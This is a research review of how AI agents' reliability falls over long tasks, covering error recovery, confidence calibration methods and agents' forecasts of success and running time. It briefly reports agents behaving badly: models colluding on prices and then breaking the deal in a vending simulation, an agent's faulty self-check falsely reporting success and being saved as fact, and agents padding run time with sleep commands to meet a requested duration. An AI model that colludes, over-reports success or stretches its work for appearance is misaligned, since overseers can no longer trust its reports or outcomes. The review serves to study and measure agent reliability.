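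The model got no worse at spotting repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed more repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and those repeats could appear only late in the run. It also mistook 39 new codes for repeats in the second half, compared with one in the first, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with. So a step that needs only recent information may stay about as reliable, while a step that relies on the whole history gets harder.

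A reliable step can still be fragile. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) covers more models and tasks, with 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task. It compares three shapes for the decline in success as tasks get longer: a straight line, a sudden threshold, and a geometric decline in which every extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. The geometric curve fits best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stays high up to some length and then collapses. When Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one, its success rate fell abruptly, from 100% with 4 links to 87% with 8 and 13% with 16. If reliability per step had stayed constant, 87% with 8 links would have meant 76% with 16.

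A geometric decline suggests that each step is equally reliable, but Mittal also found that step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The curve fits are compatible with this drop, because a geometric curve can fit better than a straight line or a sudden threshold even if the risk of failure at each step rises somewhat. Late steps may not be harder in themselves, though. Agents tended to make their first error about a third of the way through and rarely recovered, so many late steps were wrong because of an earlier error.

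Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text, because shortening the history made the decline steeper. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36% with the full history and by 50% with a shortened one. A shorter history helped in the running-total experiment, but that task needs only the latest value, while other tasks can depend on details that a shortened history leaves out.

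Most of the models Mittal tested are old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper also projects 42% success on eight-step benchmarks from an average step reliability of 0.61, but a reliability of 0.61 per step would give only about 2% over eight steps. The paper's evidence on the shape of the decline is more useful than its projections.

### Long simulations with 2026 models

Newer models also do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the latter running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, each scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. An agent's reliability at each step may therefore change with either the model or the software around it. However, these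 scores don't isolate the reliability of individual steps, because a longer sequence also has more parts that must work together.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a far longer simulation, a benchmark created by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, prices, fees and difficult suppliers over many millions of tokens, and its score is the average over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version from August in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

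A final balance shows that an agent kept a business going, but not whether its decisions got worse over the year. A poor strategy in January and several careless orders in October can cost the same amount. The broken price agreement isn't clear evidence of a decline either, since GPT-5.6 Sol might have forgotten it or undercut its rivals on purpose. To measure a decline, Andon Labs would have to score comparable decisions from early and late in the year, as Serval did with ledger entries.

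### Recovery from errors

Agents can complete long tasks partly because they recover from some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop software and websites. The agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. If the error rate is constant and only unrecovered errors are fatal, an agent that recovers from 54.8% of its errors goes 2.2 times as far on average before a fatal error as one that recovers from none.

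Recovery also improved between model generations. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8%.

Agents did no better when they recovered from some of their errors than when they recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so the figures don't show how much recovery itself helped.

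Duan and colleagues also found that a past error isn't always a bad sign. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of other later errors. The agents may have reused a fix that was still in their history. The repeated errors may also have been easier to fix.

Agents can recover more easily when something outside the model reveals the error. For example, a desktop agent that types in the wrong field can see the result on the screen. The ledger counter gave no such clue, and when Serval raised one of its past values by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later record came with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps every time.

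When a model reviews its own decisions without feedback, it can introduce about as many errors as it corrects. In *SIRIS* (2026), models decided whether a recommendation still held when the simulator behind it contained errors, and then reviewed their decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Greater ability may not solve this problem. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of three older models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find.

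Longer runs also make errors harder to locate. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models that reviewed agents' logs were 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error in longer runs.

If an agent saves a mistake to memory, the mistake can outlast the run. In one robotics experiment in *SEAR* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The program reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the agent stopped whenever the program reported success, it ended 637 attempts without trying to grasp the object again. The agent had also saved the program's result as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6% overall, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup. Identical setups often gave very different scores in these experiments, so the faulty check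 may not explain the whole gap.

### What an estimate needs besides the number of steps

An agent can't estimate its reliability on long tasks from its record on short ones without a correction, and the size of that correction varies too much for a general rule. Some parts of Serval's ledger task stayed about equally reliable for 400 steps, while gpt-oss-20b lost 31.5 points on steps it had already shown it could do. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers use tasks of different lengths with comparable beginnings and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. An agent could use such results for its own kind of work to estimate how much reliability it loses on longer tasks.

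Before starting, the agent should consider how much information it will have to track, how far back its later steps will reach, and how far ahead it must look when making early choices. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between alternative ways to continue a piece of work, and were less accurate when the consequences appeared later. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent should therefore be less confident in a choice of database that affects the next three hours of work than in a choice it can test immediately.

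During the run, unresolved errors matter more than the number of steps completed. An estimate should include the chance that the agent notices an error and fixes it before other work depends on it. A method developed by Duan and colleagues predicted with 74% to 77% accuracy whether an agent would recover from an error, using at most the five latest steps. However, the method started from an error that the researchers had already found, while an agent also has to allow for errors it hasn't found. If nothing in the task would have exposed those errors, a long stretch without visible problems is weak evidence that there are none.

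## From confidence in each step to confidence in the whole task

The simplest way to get whole-task confidence is to multiply the step confidences together. The result is exact if those confidences are right, the steps fail independently, and any wrong step ruins the task. Real runs can break all of these conditions, and the resulting errors partly cancel.

### The product rule

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all T independent steps right is p^T. At 95% per step, it gets all twenty steps of a twenty-step task right about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

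Small errors in p become large errors in the predicted success rate for the whole task. An agent that believes its steps are 99% reliable when they are 95% expects to complete 82% of twenty-step tasks. It is overconfident by 4 percentage points on each step and by 46 on the whole task. Over 100 steps, it would expect a success rate of 37% and achieve 0.6%.

Even rounding the confidence in each step can change the confidence in the whole task. A step confidence of "99%" could be rounded from anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, so the confidence in completing twenty steps could be anywhere from 74% to 90%.

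An agent that repairs some of its errors completes more tasks than it would expect from multiplying its confidence in each step. Suppose it gets 95% of its steps right and repairs half of its errors, which is close to the recovery rate of the desktop agents in *When to Intervene?*. Then only 2.5% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes 0.975^20 = 60% of twenty-step tasks. If it multiplied its step confidences, it would expect to complete only 0.95^20 = 36%, even though each confidence is accurate.

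During a run, an agent should estimate its chance of success by multiplying its confidence in each remaining step and in each completed step it couldn't confirm. With twenty steps at 95% each, the estimate starts at 36%. If the agent can confirm each step as it goes, the estimate should rise to 60% after ten steps and 100% at the end. If it can't confirm anything, the estimate should stay at 36% throughout. A common shortcut is to multiply only the confidences of the steps taken so far, which gives an estimate that falls from 95% after one step to 60% after ten and 36% at the end. Lin and colleagues saw this problem in an agent that looked up articles to answer 300 questions. The running product started far above the agent's success rate and ended below it.

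### Steps that succeed or fail together

The product can underestimate an agent's chance of success even when the agent never corrects its mistakes. Suppose its failure rate is 1% per step on half of its tasks and 9% per step on the other half. Its average step reliability is 95%, so the product rule again gives 36% for twenty steps. But it completes 82% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 48% overall. The same mixing of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall in METR's data.

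If the agent can tell which kind of task it has, it can state 99% or 91% confidence at each step, and multiplying the step confidences will give the right whole-task probability for either kind. If it can't tell at the start, it can learn from its results. After ten correct steps, there is a 70% chance that the task is one of the easier ones, so the eleventh step has a 96.6% chance of being right. After nineteen correct steps, the last step has a 97.7% chance of being right.

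Multiplying these rising probabilities gives the correct answer of 48%. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds however the steps depend on each other:

P(all T steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × … × P(step T right | steps 1 to T − 1 right)

Each factor is one minus the hazard at that step, so an agent needs to know how reliable the step is when every earlier step has gone well. Its average reliability on that step can differ, because the average also includes runs that have already gone wrong.

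Lin and colleagues prove that even if an agent's confidence is calibrated at every step, the product of those confidences may not be calibrated for the whole task. In their example, both steps of a two-step task succeed if a single coin toss lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that states 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated on the steps, but the product is 25%, while the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead heads makes only step 1 succeed and tails makes only step 2 succeed, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task always fails.

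For two steps, the gap depends on the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With the coin, both square roots equal 0.5. A correlation of 1 adds 0.25 to the product and a correlation of −1 subtracts 0.25.

If two steps are each 95% reliable, the chance of getting both right is between 90% and 95%, so the correlation between their errors hardly matters. With twenty such steps, the chance of getting all of them right could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The agent can then infer almost nothing about the whole task from step reliabilities unless it also knows how its errors cluster.

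Lin and colleagues' other proposition extends the formula to longer tasks. Let p be a step's overall success rate, q its success rate when all earlier steps were right, and R the chance that all earlier steps were right. Then

q − p = ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R) / R)

where ρ is now the correlation between getting this step right and having a clean record so far. The last square root grows as R falls, so the same correlation matters more late in a task. With p = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, a clean record raises the chance of getting the next step right to 95.7% if R is 0.9, and to 97.2% if R is 0.5.

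The proposition also shows that the error of the product can't exceed the sum of the differences between q and p over all the steps. This limit is useful mainly for short tasks. With twenty steps at 90% reliability, a constant correlation of about 0.13 raises the limit above 1, which the error can't exceed anyway.

### Which error is larger in practice

Overconfidence at each step makes the product of the step confidences too high, while positive correlation between steps makes it too low. To compare the two effects, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model released in 2024, answer chains of four unrelated questions, either school maths problems from GSM8K or general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model answered each chain in one shared conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains for each combination of dataset and conversation format. A chain succeeded if all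 four answers were right.

| Questions | Answers right | Calibration error (ECE) per step | Chains fully right | Calibration error (ECE) of the product | Correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, shared conversation | 78% | 0.18 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Maths, separate conversations | 79% | 0.18 | 38% | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, shared conversation | 74% | 0.16 | 29% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
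| Trivia, separate conversations | 73% | 0.20 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The model's average step confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, far above its accuracy. Multiplying the step confidences together made the calibration error two to three times as large.

On the shared maths chains, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 0.84, while the product of its true accuracies was 0.37 and its actual success rate was 0.42. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 0.47, and ignoring the correlation between steps lowered it by only 0.05. A correction fitted to the results of other chains cut the error to between 0.04 and 0.18 without modelling dependence between steps, which also suggests that overconfidence was the main problem.

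These chains were unlikely to show much correlation, because no question depended on an earlier answer. Even the value of 0.09 is barely distinguishable from zero, and it is the only positive result among four tests.

The correlation had a larger effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by giving text commands and reading the results. Lin and colleagues used an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It made 512 runs across 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The average run took 34 steps, and 51% of runs succeeded.

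ALFWorld comes with a hand-written planner that can find the remaining steps to the goal from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as right if it didn't lengthen the planner's remaining route. This gave them an exact label for every step, which most agent benchmarks lack.

Multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.490, but the true chance of getting all 20 right was 0.622. At 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the true chance was 0.274. These figures are for avoiding a wrong step, not for finishing the chore. The difference at each step is small, since 0.490 corresponds to an average success rate of 96.5% per step and 0.622 to 97.7%.

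Part of the correlation arises because some games are harder than others. Lin and colleagues removed this effect by comparing runs of the same game, which reduced the correlation between getting a step right and having a clean record from 0.079 to 0.035. The remaining correlation may come from errors that lead to more errors, but its interval (0.002 to 0.067) barely excludes zero. An agent that recognises hard games early could therefore avoid much of the error from multiplying step confidences.

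The correlation also depends heavily on which steps count as right. When Lin and colleagues counted only steps that made progress as right, the correlation within games rose to 0.395. With Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model, the same change raised it from 0.021, which is too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.265.

Unlike the model that answered the question chains, the ALFWorld agent was underconfident about its steps. Its step confidence was 22 percentage points below its accuracy over the first ten steps and 31 points below it over the last ten. Underconfidence compounds too. If an agent states 74% confidence in steps that are really 96% reliable, multiplying over ten steps gives 5% instead of 66%. Yet late in its runs, the ALFWorld agent was overconfident about the whole task, so we can't infer the direction of the error in one kind of confidence from the error in the other.

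A badly calibrated product can still rank runs fairly well. For the Qwen agent, the running product separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.73, but a prediction based only on the number of steps taken scored 0.76. Failed runs in ALFWorld tend to continue until the step limit, and the running product falls with every step, so much of its ability to rank runs may come from run length.

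### When a wrong step doesn't end the run

Under the product rule, any wrong step makes the whole task fail. But agents retry failed tool calls, rephrase searches and change their plans, so a run can include a wrong step and still succeed. The chance of success is therefore not the same as the chance of getting every step right.

How much retries help depends on how many the agent is allowed. Suppose a task needs twenty successful steps, each attempt at a step works 95% of the time, and the agent always notices a failed attempt and can try again. With a limit of twenty attempts in total, it completes the task 36% of the time. One spare attempt raises this to 72%, and two raise it to 91%. The agent's confidence in each step is the same in all three cases, so it can't estimate its chance of completing the task without accounting for the limit on attempts.

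In about 60% of the ALFWorld runs with a wrong step, the agent later recovered enough that the planner's remaining route returned to its length before the first error. Yet only 10% of all runs with a wrong step succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo its errors. Difficult games probably also make both errors and failure more likely.

The reported figures imply that about 22% of the Qwen agent's runs with no wrong step still failed. Under the lenient definition, looking into an empty cupboard can count as right because it leaves the agent no further from its goal, but enough such steps will use up the budget.

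One way to make the multiplication valid is to define a step as right if the task can still succeed after it. A repairable mistake then counts as right, and the chain rule gives the exact chance of success. But nobody can directly observe during a run whether the task can still succeed, and estimating this is as hard as estimating the chance of success.

A method by Tran-Truong and Le, which Lin and colleagues describe, avoids labelling steps as right or wrong. It models a run as a series of moves between states, two of which are final: success and failure. As an invented example, suppose that an agent that is on track has a 5% chance of finishing at the next step and a 3% chance of getting stuck. An agent that is stuck has a 20% chance of getting back on track and a 5% chance of failing for good. Otherwise it stays where it is. The chances of eventual success, r, then satisfy

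r_on track = 0.05 + 0.92 r_on track + 0.03 r_stuck

r_stuck = 0.20 r_on track + 0.75 r_stuck

Solving the model gives a 89% chance of success for an agent that is on track and 71% for one that is stuck. The estimate falls when the agent gets stuck and rises when it recovers, whereas a running product can't rise. The model's weakness is that it depends on someone choosing the states well. This simple version gives 71% both to an agent that has just got stuck and to one that has been stuck for thirty steps and has two left, even though the second is in a worse position.

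### Passing uncertainty from one step to the next

Multiplying step confidences also gives two equally confident steps the same influence, even if one opens a file and the other sends an email that the agent can't take back. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) instead weights each step's uncertainty by the current state and what has happened so far, then adds up the results. Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. With equal weights, the run's uncertainty is 0.27. If the middle step is critical and gets a weight of 0.6, with 0.2 for each of the others, the run's uncertainty is 0.40.

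SAUP needs an uncertainty value for every step and a way to set the weights. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *UProp* that SAUP trains a hidden Markov model to set the weights. This is a statistical model that infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. They note that the training requires correct labels from the kind of task on which SAUP will be used. Anyone applying SAUP to a new kind of work must therefore label runs of that work first.

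Oh and colleagues class SAUP as a weighted average whose weights add up to 1, so the score doesn't rise just because a run has more steps. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.05, a run of twenty steps gets the same score as a run of one, even though it has more chances to go wrong. The score isn't a probability of failure, though it may still help to rank runs of similar length.

UProp, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, asks how much of the uncertainty in a decision comes from earlier decisions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to look for a file in either of two folders, and its choice fully determines its next command. Once it has chosen, nothing about the next command is uncertain. Before it chooses, the next command has one bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited from the choice of folder. In general,

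H(y_t) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1)) + inherited uncertainty

where H is entropy and y_t is the decision at step t. The inherited part is the mutual information between the decision and those before it, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions would reveal about this one.

Calculating this exactly would require exploring every path the agent might take, so UProp samples some of them. At each step until the run ends, it draws ten possible decisions from the model and follows one at random. The more the ten decisions differ from the one followed, the more uncertainty UProp passes on to later steps. It repeats the run ten times, averages the results and adjusts for run length so that long runs don't automatically score as more uncertain.

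UProp needs no labels, but it does need the model's output probabilities and many samples. For an eight-step task, ten runs with ten samples per step require 800 generated decisions instead of eight. UProp also needs an environment that can be reset, because repeating a run that sends messages or deletes files would have those effects again.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on a benchmark of Linux tasks and on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions. UProp's AUROC averaged 0.771 on the Linux tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, which averaged the entropy of each step over the same samples. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered UProp's scores on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, so that part is useful, but a plain average achieves most of UProp's performance.

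A UProp score measures how varied an agent's decisions are, not how likely the agent is to fail. An agent choosing between two equally good search terms has high entropy but little risk, while the small models in *Pigeonholing* had lower entropy as they became less accurate. Estimating the chance of success from a UProp score would therefore require calibrating the score against real outcomes.

### How these methods fared in a wider comparison

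In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared many ways of scoring finished runs. They used five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. Three of the sets come from τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer.

The best method modelled on SAUP averaged an AUROC of 0.434 on τ²-bench, slightly worse than guessing. The best simple rule, which used only the probability the model gave to its last action, averaged 0.53. This isn't a direct test of SAUP, because the benchmarks lack the labels needed to train its weights, and SAUP was designed for agents that write out a thought before each action. The results do suggest that weighting steps is hard to transfer without those labels. UProp doesn't appear in the main results.

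Simple ways of combining confidence scores across steps were also unreliable. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the probabilities of its actions over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, taking the least certain turn (with probabilities adjusted for the length of each action) gave 0.72 on the retail tasks but 0.24 on the telecom tasks. Across all combinations of score, model and task set, 91 of 240 results were below 0.5. Oh and colleagues got similarly weak results with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, where averages over turns or tokens scored between 0.47 and 0.69.

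Scores based on the whole run did better than action probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan asked each model to read the record of its run and judge whether it had succeeded. They also ran each task three more times and checked whether the agent took similar actions. The average AUROC was 0.71 for comparing actions across runs, 0.69 for self-assessment and 0.63 for action probabilities. These averages use the best score of each type for every model and task set, so all three are higher than they would be in practice. The differences are small, and the individual scores typically have margins of about 0.10 either way because the task sets are small.

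Consistency across runs can't be reduced to consistency at each step, because an agent may choose the same next action every time and still end up with very different results, depending on what happens afterwards. In a follow-up on the airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation so far fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action. The resulting scores reached an AUROC of at most 0.588, a weaker signal than complete extra runs gave.

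Agreement between runs can mislead too. On the telecom tasks, GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and a score based on whether its runs reached the same outcome had an AUROC of 0.34. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, so agreement did not indicate success.

Self-assessment takes one extra model call, while checking consistency requires three more complete runs, which may be impractical for a task that takes hours. Every score in the comparison also requires a finished run. The scores can help someone decide whether to accept a result, but Bouchard and Chauhan didn't test whether the scores could be used during a run to decide, say at step ten, that the agent should stop.

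## What agents predict before they start: chance of success and time needed

Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs an estimate before the run begins, when the agent has little more than the task description. Researchers have asked models to estimate their chance of success and the time they will take. The newest agents' time forecasts respond well to task length when the tasks are very different, but nobody seems to have tested whether their success estimates also respond well to it.

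### A slope test for success estimates

To test whether an agent's estimates respond correctly to task length, researchers could take tasks with known human completion times, ask the agent for its chance of success on each, and then let it attempt them. They would fit METR's logistic curve once to the outcomes and once to the stated chances, then divide the slope for the stated chances by the slope for the outcomes. The ratio is 1 if the estimates respond correctly to length and 0 if they ignore it.

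Suppose the tasks range from 30 minutes to 8 hours, a 16-fold increase. The agent's actual success rate falls from 80% to 20%, while its average estimate falls from 77% to 70%. The log-odds fall by

actual: ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.20/0.80) = 2.77

stated: ln(0.77/0.23) − ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.36

The slope of the agent's estimates is about 13% of the correct slope (0.36/2.77). The actual odds of success halve each time task length doubles, but the agent's stated odds fall by only 9%. The agent is underconfident by 3 percentage points on the shortest tasks and overconfident by 50 points on the longest.

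A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee calibration. An agent whose stated odds are always four times too high has the correct slope, but it gives itself a 94% chance where it succeeds 80% of the time and a 50% chance where it succeeds 20% of the time. Checking calibration therefore also requires the signed gap at each length.

Fitting the curve to the stated probabilities is also better than averaging their log-odds. An agent that correctly states 99% on half of its tasks and 61% on the rest succeeds 80% of the time, but its average log-odds correspond to 93%. Averaging log-odds would make such an agent look overconfident because it can tell easy tasks from hard ones.

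METR's tasks would suit this test because METR already has human completion times and repeated runs for most of them. The closest published evidence concerns difficulty in general. In *Blind Spots*, estimates fell by less than success rates did on the harder of two task sets. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that models' calibration on multiple-choice questions was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Both results are weak evidence for a ratio below 1, but neither study varied task length.

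### Advance estimates on short coding tasks

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that a model can answer in a single response. They showed each task to Llama, GPT and Claude models and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt. They also told the models that a later failure would be very costly. Each model attempted the task in a separate session.

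Every model was overconfident despite the warning, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because a model that reasons could solve the whole task before giving its estimate. Agents in use today normally reason first, so their estimates may be better or worse than these.

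### Nine contracts with a dollar at stake

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task. The model could decline a contract. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for a correct solution and lost a dollar for a wrong one. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success, and it could still see its earlier contracts, code and results.

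The tasks came from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that accepted only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned most from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than some of them. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Average estimates of success stayed above 50%, although the models could solve only half the tasks.

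The successful models mainly learned to decline more often, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones barely improved. Declining more can raise earnings even if that ability stays the same. A model that accepts three-quarters of the solvable tasks and a quarter of the unsolvable ones earns 25 cents per contract, and nothing if it accepts them all.

Small changes in confidence led to large changes in behaviour because the models were risk-averse. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold. If the possible gain and loss were equal, a model that maximised expected profit would have a threshold of 50%. A model with a threshold of 75% gives losing a dollar three times the weight of winning one. It would accept a contract at an estimated 78% chance of success and decline the same contract at 72%.

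The instructions also told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so some may have been following that advice rather than learning from their results. The experiment left out tasks that only some models could solve, which may be the hardest for a model to judge.

Learning to be less confident in general wouldn't correct an estimate that ignores task length. Suppose the agent in the slope example lowered all its odds by the same factor until its average estimate matched its average success rate of 50%. It would then estimate about a 55% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 45% on eight-hour tasks, and both estimates would still be wrong by about 25 points. To correct them, the agent would need to learn from failures sorted by task length, which this experiment didn't provide.

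### Forecasts of running time

Time forecasts are easier to check because each run's actual time can be measured exactly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how forecasts change with run length by plotting predicted against actual time on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 means a run ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and a slope of 0 means the agent gives the same forecast however long the run takes.

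In a preliminary study, agents had to rebuild programs from compiled versions and documentation. Each agent had to begin its output with an estimate of the minutes it would need. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, but its estimates varied too little with the actual length of the run. Its runs lasted from 10 to 177 minutes, and the line fitted to its predicted against actual times had a slope of only 0.24. If that line passes through the two averages, the agent would predict about an hour for a 10-minute run and about two hours for a 177-minute run.

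GPT-5.5, running in Codex, predicted an average of 72 minutes per task but took 17.5. Only 1% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.8. The two agents' forecasts were about equally insensitive to task length. Claude Opus 4.8 did better mainly because its usual running time happened to be close to its usual guess. On its runs of less than 25 minutes, it overestimated about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

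The main study used newer agents and the full set of 222 tasks, with the forecast and the run in separate sessions.

| Agent | Tasks | Forecast relative to actual time | Slope | Forecast for a run ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rebuilding programs | 1.2× | 0.24 | 1.7 times as long |
| GPT-5.5 | Rebuilding programs | 4.1× | 0.19 | 1.5 times as long |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 222 varied tasks | 1.3× | 0.89 | 7.8 times as long |
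| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 varied tasks | 3× | 0.89 | 7.8 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 222 varied tasks | 1.4× | 1.12 | 13 times as long |

All three newer agents usually overestimated how long tasks would take. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too high on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

The higher slopes may not mean that newer agents judge length better. The 222 tasks range from multiple-choice questions to research projects, so an agent can get a good slope just by recognising what kind of task it has. It might still be poor at telling a 20-minute program from a two-hour one. The comparison would be fairer if the same agents had forecast both sets of tasks in the same way.

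A slope below 1 can also come from luck during the run. Suppose an agent always gives the best possible forecast of log running time. Its slope is then

slope = variance of the forecasts / variance of the actual log times

If half the variation in log running time comes from unforeseeable events, even this ideal agent has a slope of 0.5. Researchers can avoid this problem by regressing actual time on the forecast, rather than the forecast on actual time, because the ideal slope is then 1 however much luck is involved. The success test also avoids it because it compares both curves with human task length.

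Another preliminary study varied what the agent knew when it made its forecast. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol saw either the task description alone, the description and the program's documentation, or both plus a sandbox to experiment in. The extra information didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and it led GPT-5.6 Sol to predict longer running times. In these experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour whatever the task, while Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes. To forecast its running time, an agent therefore has to predict when it will decide to stop, and the documentation doesn't contain that information.

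Agents distinguish their own speed from a person's. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would take, Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long.

### Asking for a duration instead of a forecast

A user who needs to know when a run will end can also tell the agent how long to work. GPT-6 Astra's time forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, but when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told it how long to work, it typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.2. It finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, compared with 39% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Claude Fable 5.1. When the requested time was 16 times as long, GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times.

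An agent can keep to a schedule without needing the time. Of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs whose logs could be classified, 14 ended with the agent running a sleep command after it appeared to have finished, and 74 ended with it rechecking earlier work. For all three agents, the longest requested time produced a better score than the shortest on only about a quarter of tasks.

The same behaviour could make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because an agent that states a time and then starts work in the same session can stretch or cut its work to match. Running the forecast and the task in separate sessions prevents this.

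### Tasks that take seconds

Earlier models did worse on much shorter tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug. Most of the tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. Forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. For the two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, the correlations were too close to zero to be meaningful.

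OLMo3-7B predicted 1.8 times the actual duration for easy tasks but only 0.4 times for very hard ones, as happens when forecasts vary too little from task to task.

When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the model's median overestimate of the time needed fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning making the runs longer, and so closer to GPT-5's guesses, rather than to better forecasts.

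Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs chosen to be misleading, they scored between 46% and 58%. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right when the task that looked harder was faster. Some of these pairs differed by less than a second, so the result is better evidence that GPT-5 relies on apparent difficulty than that it can't rank tasks by duration.

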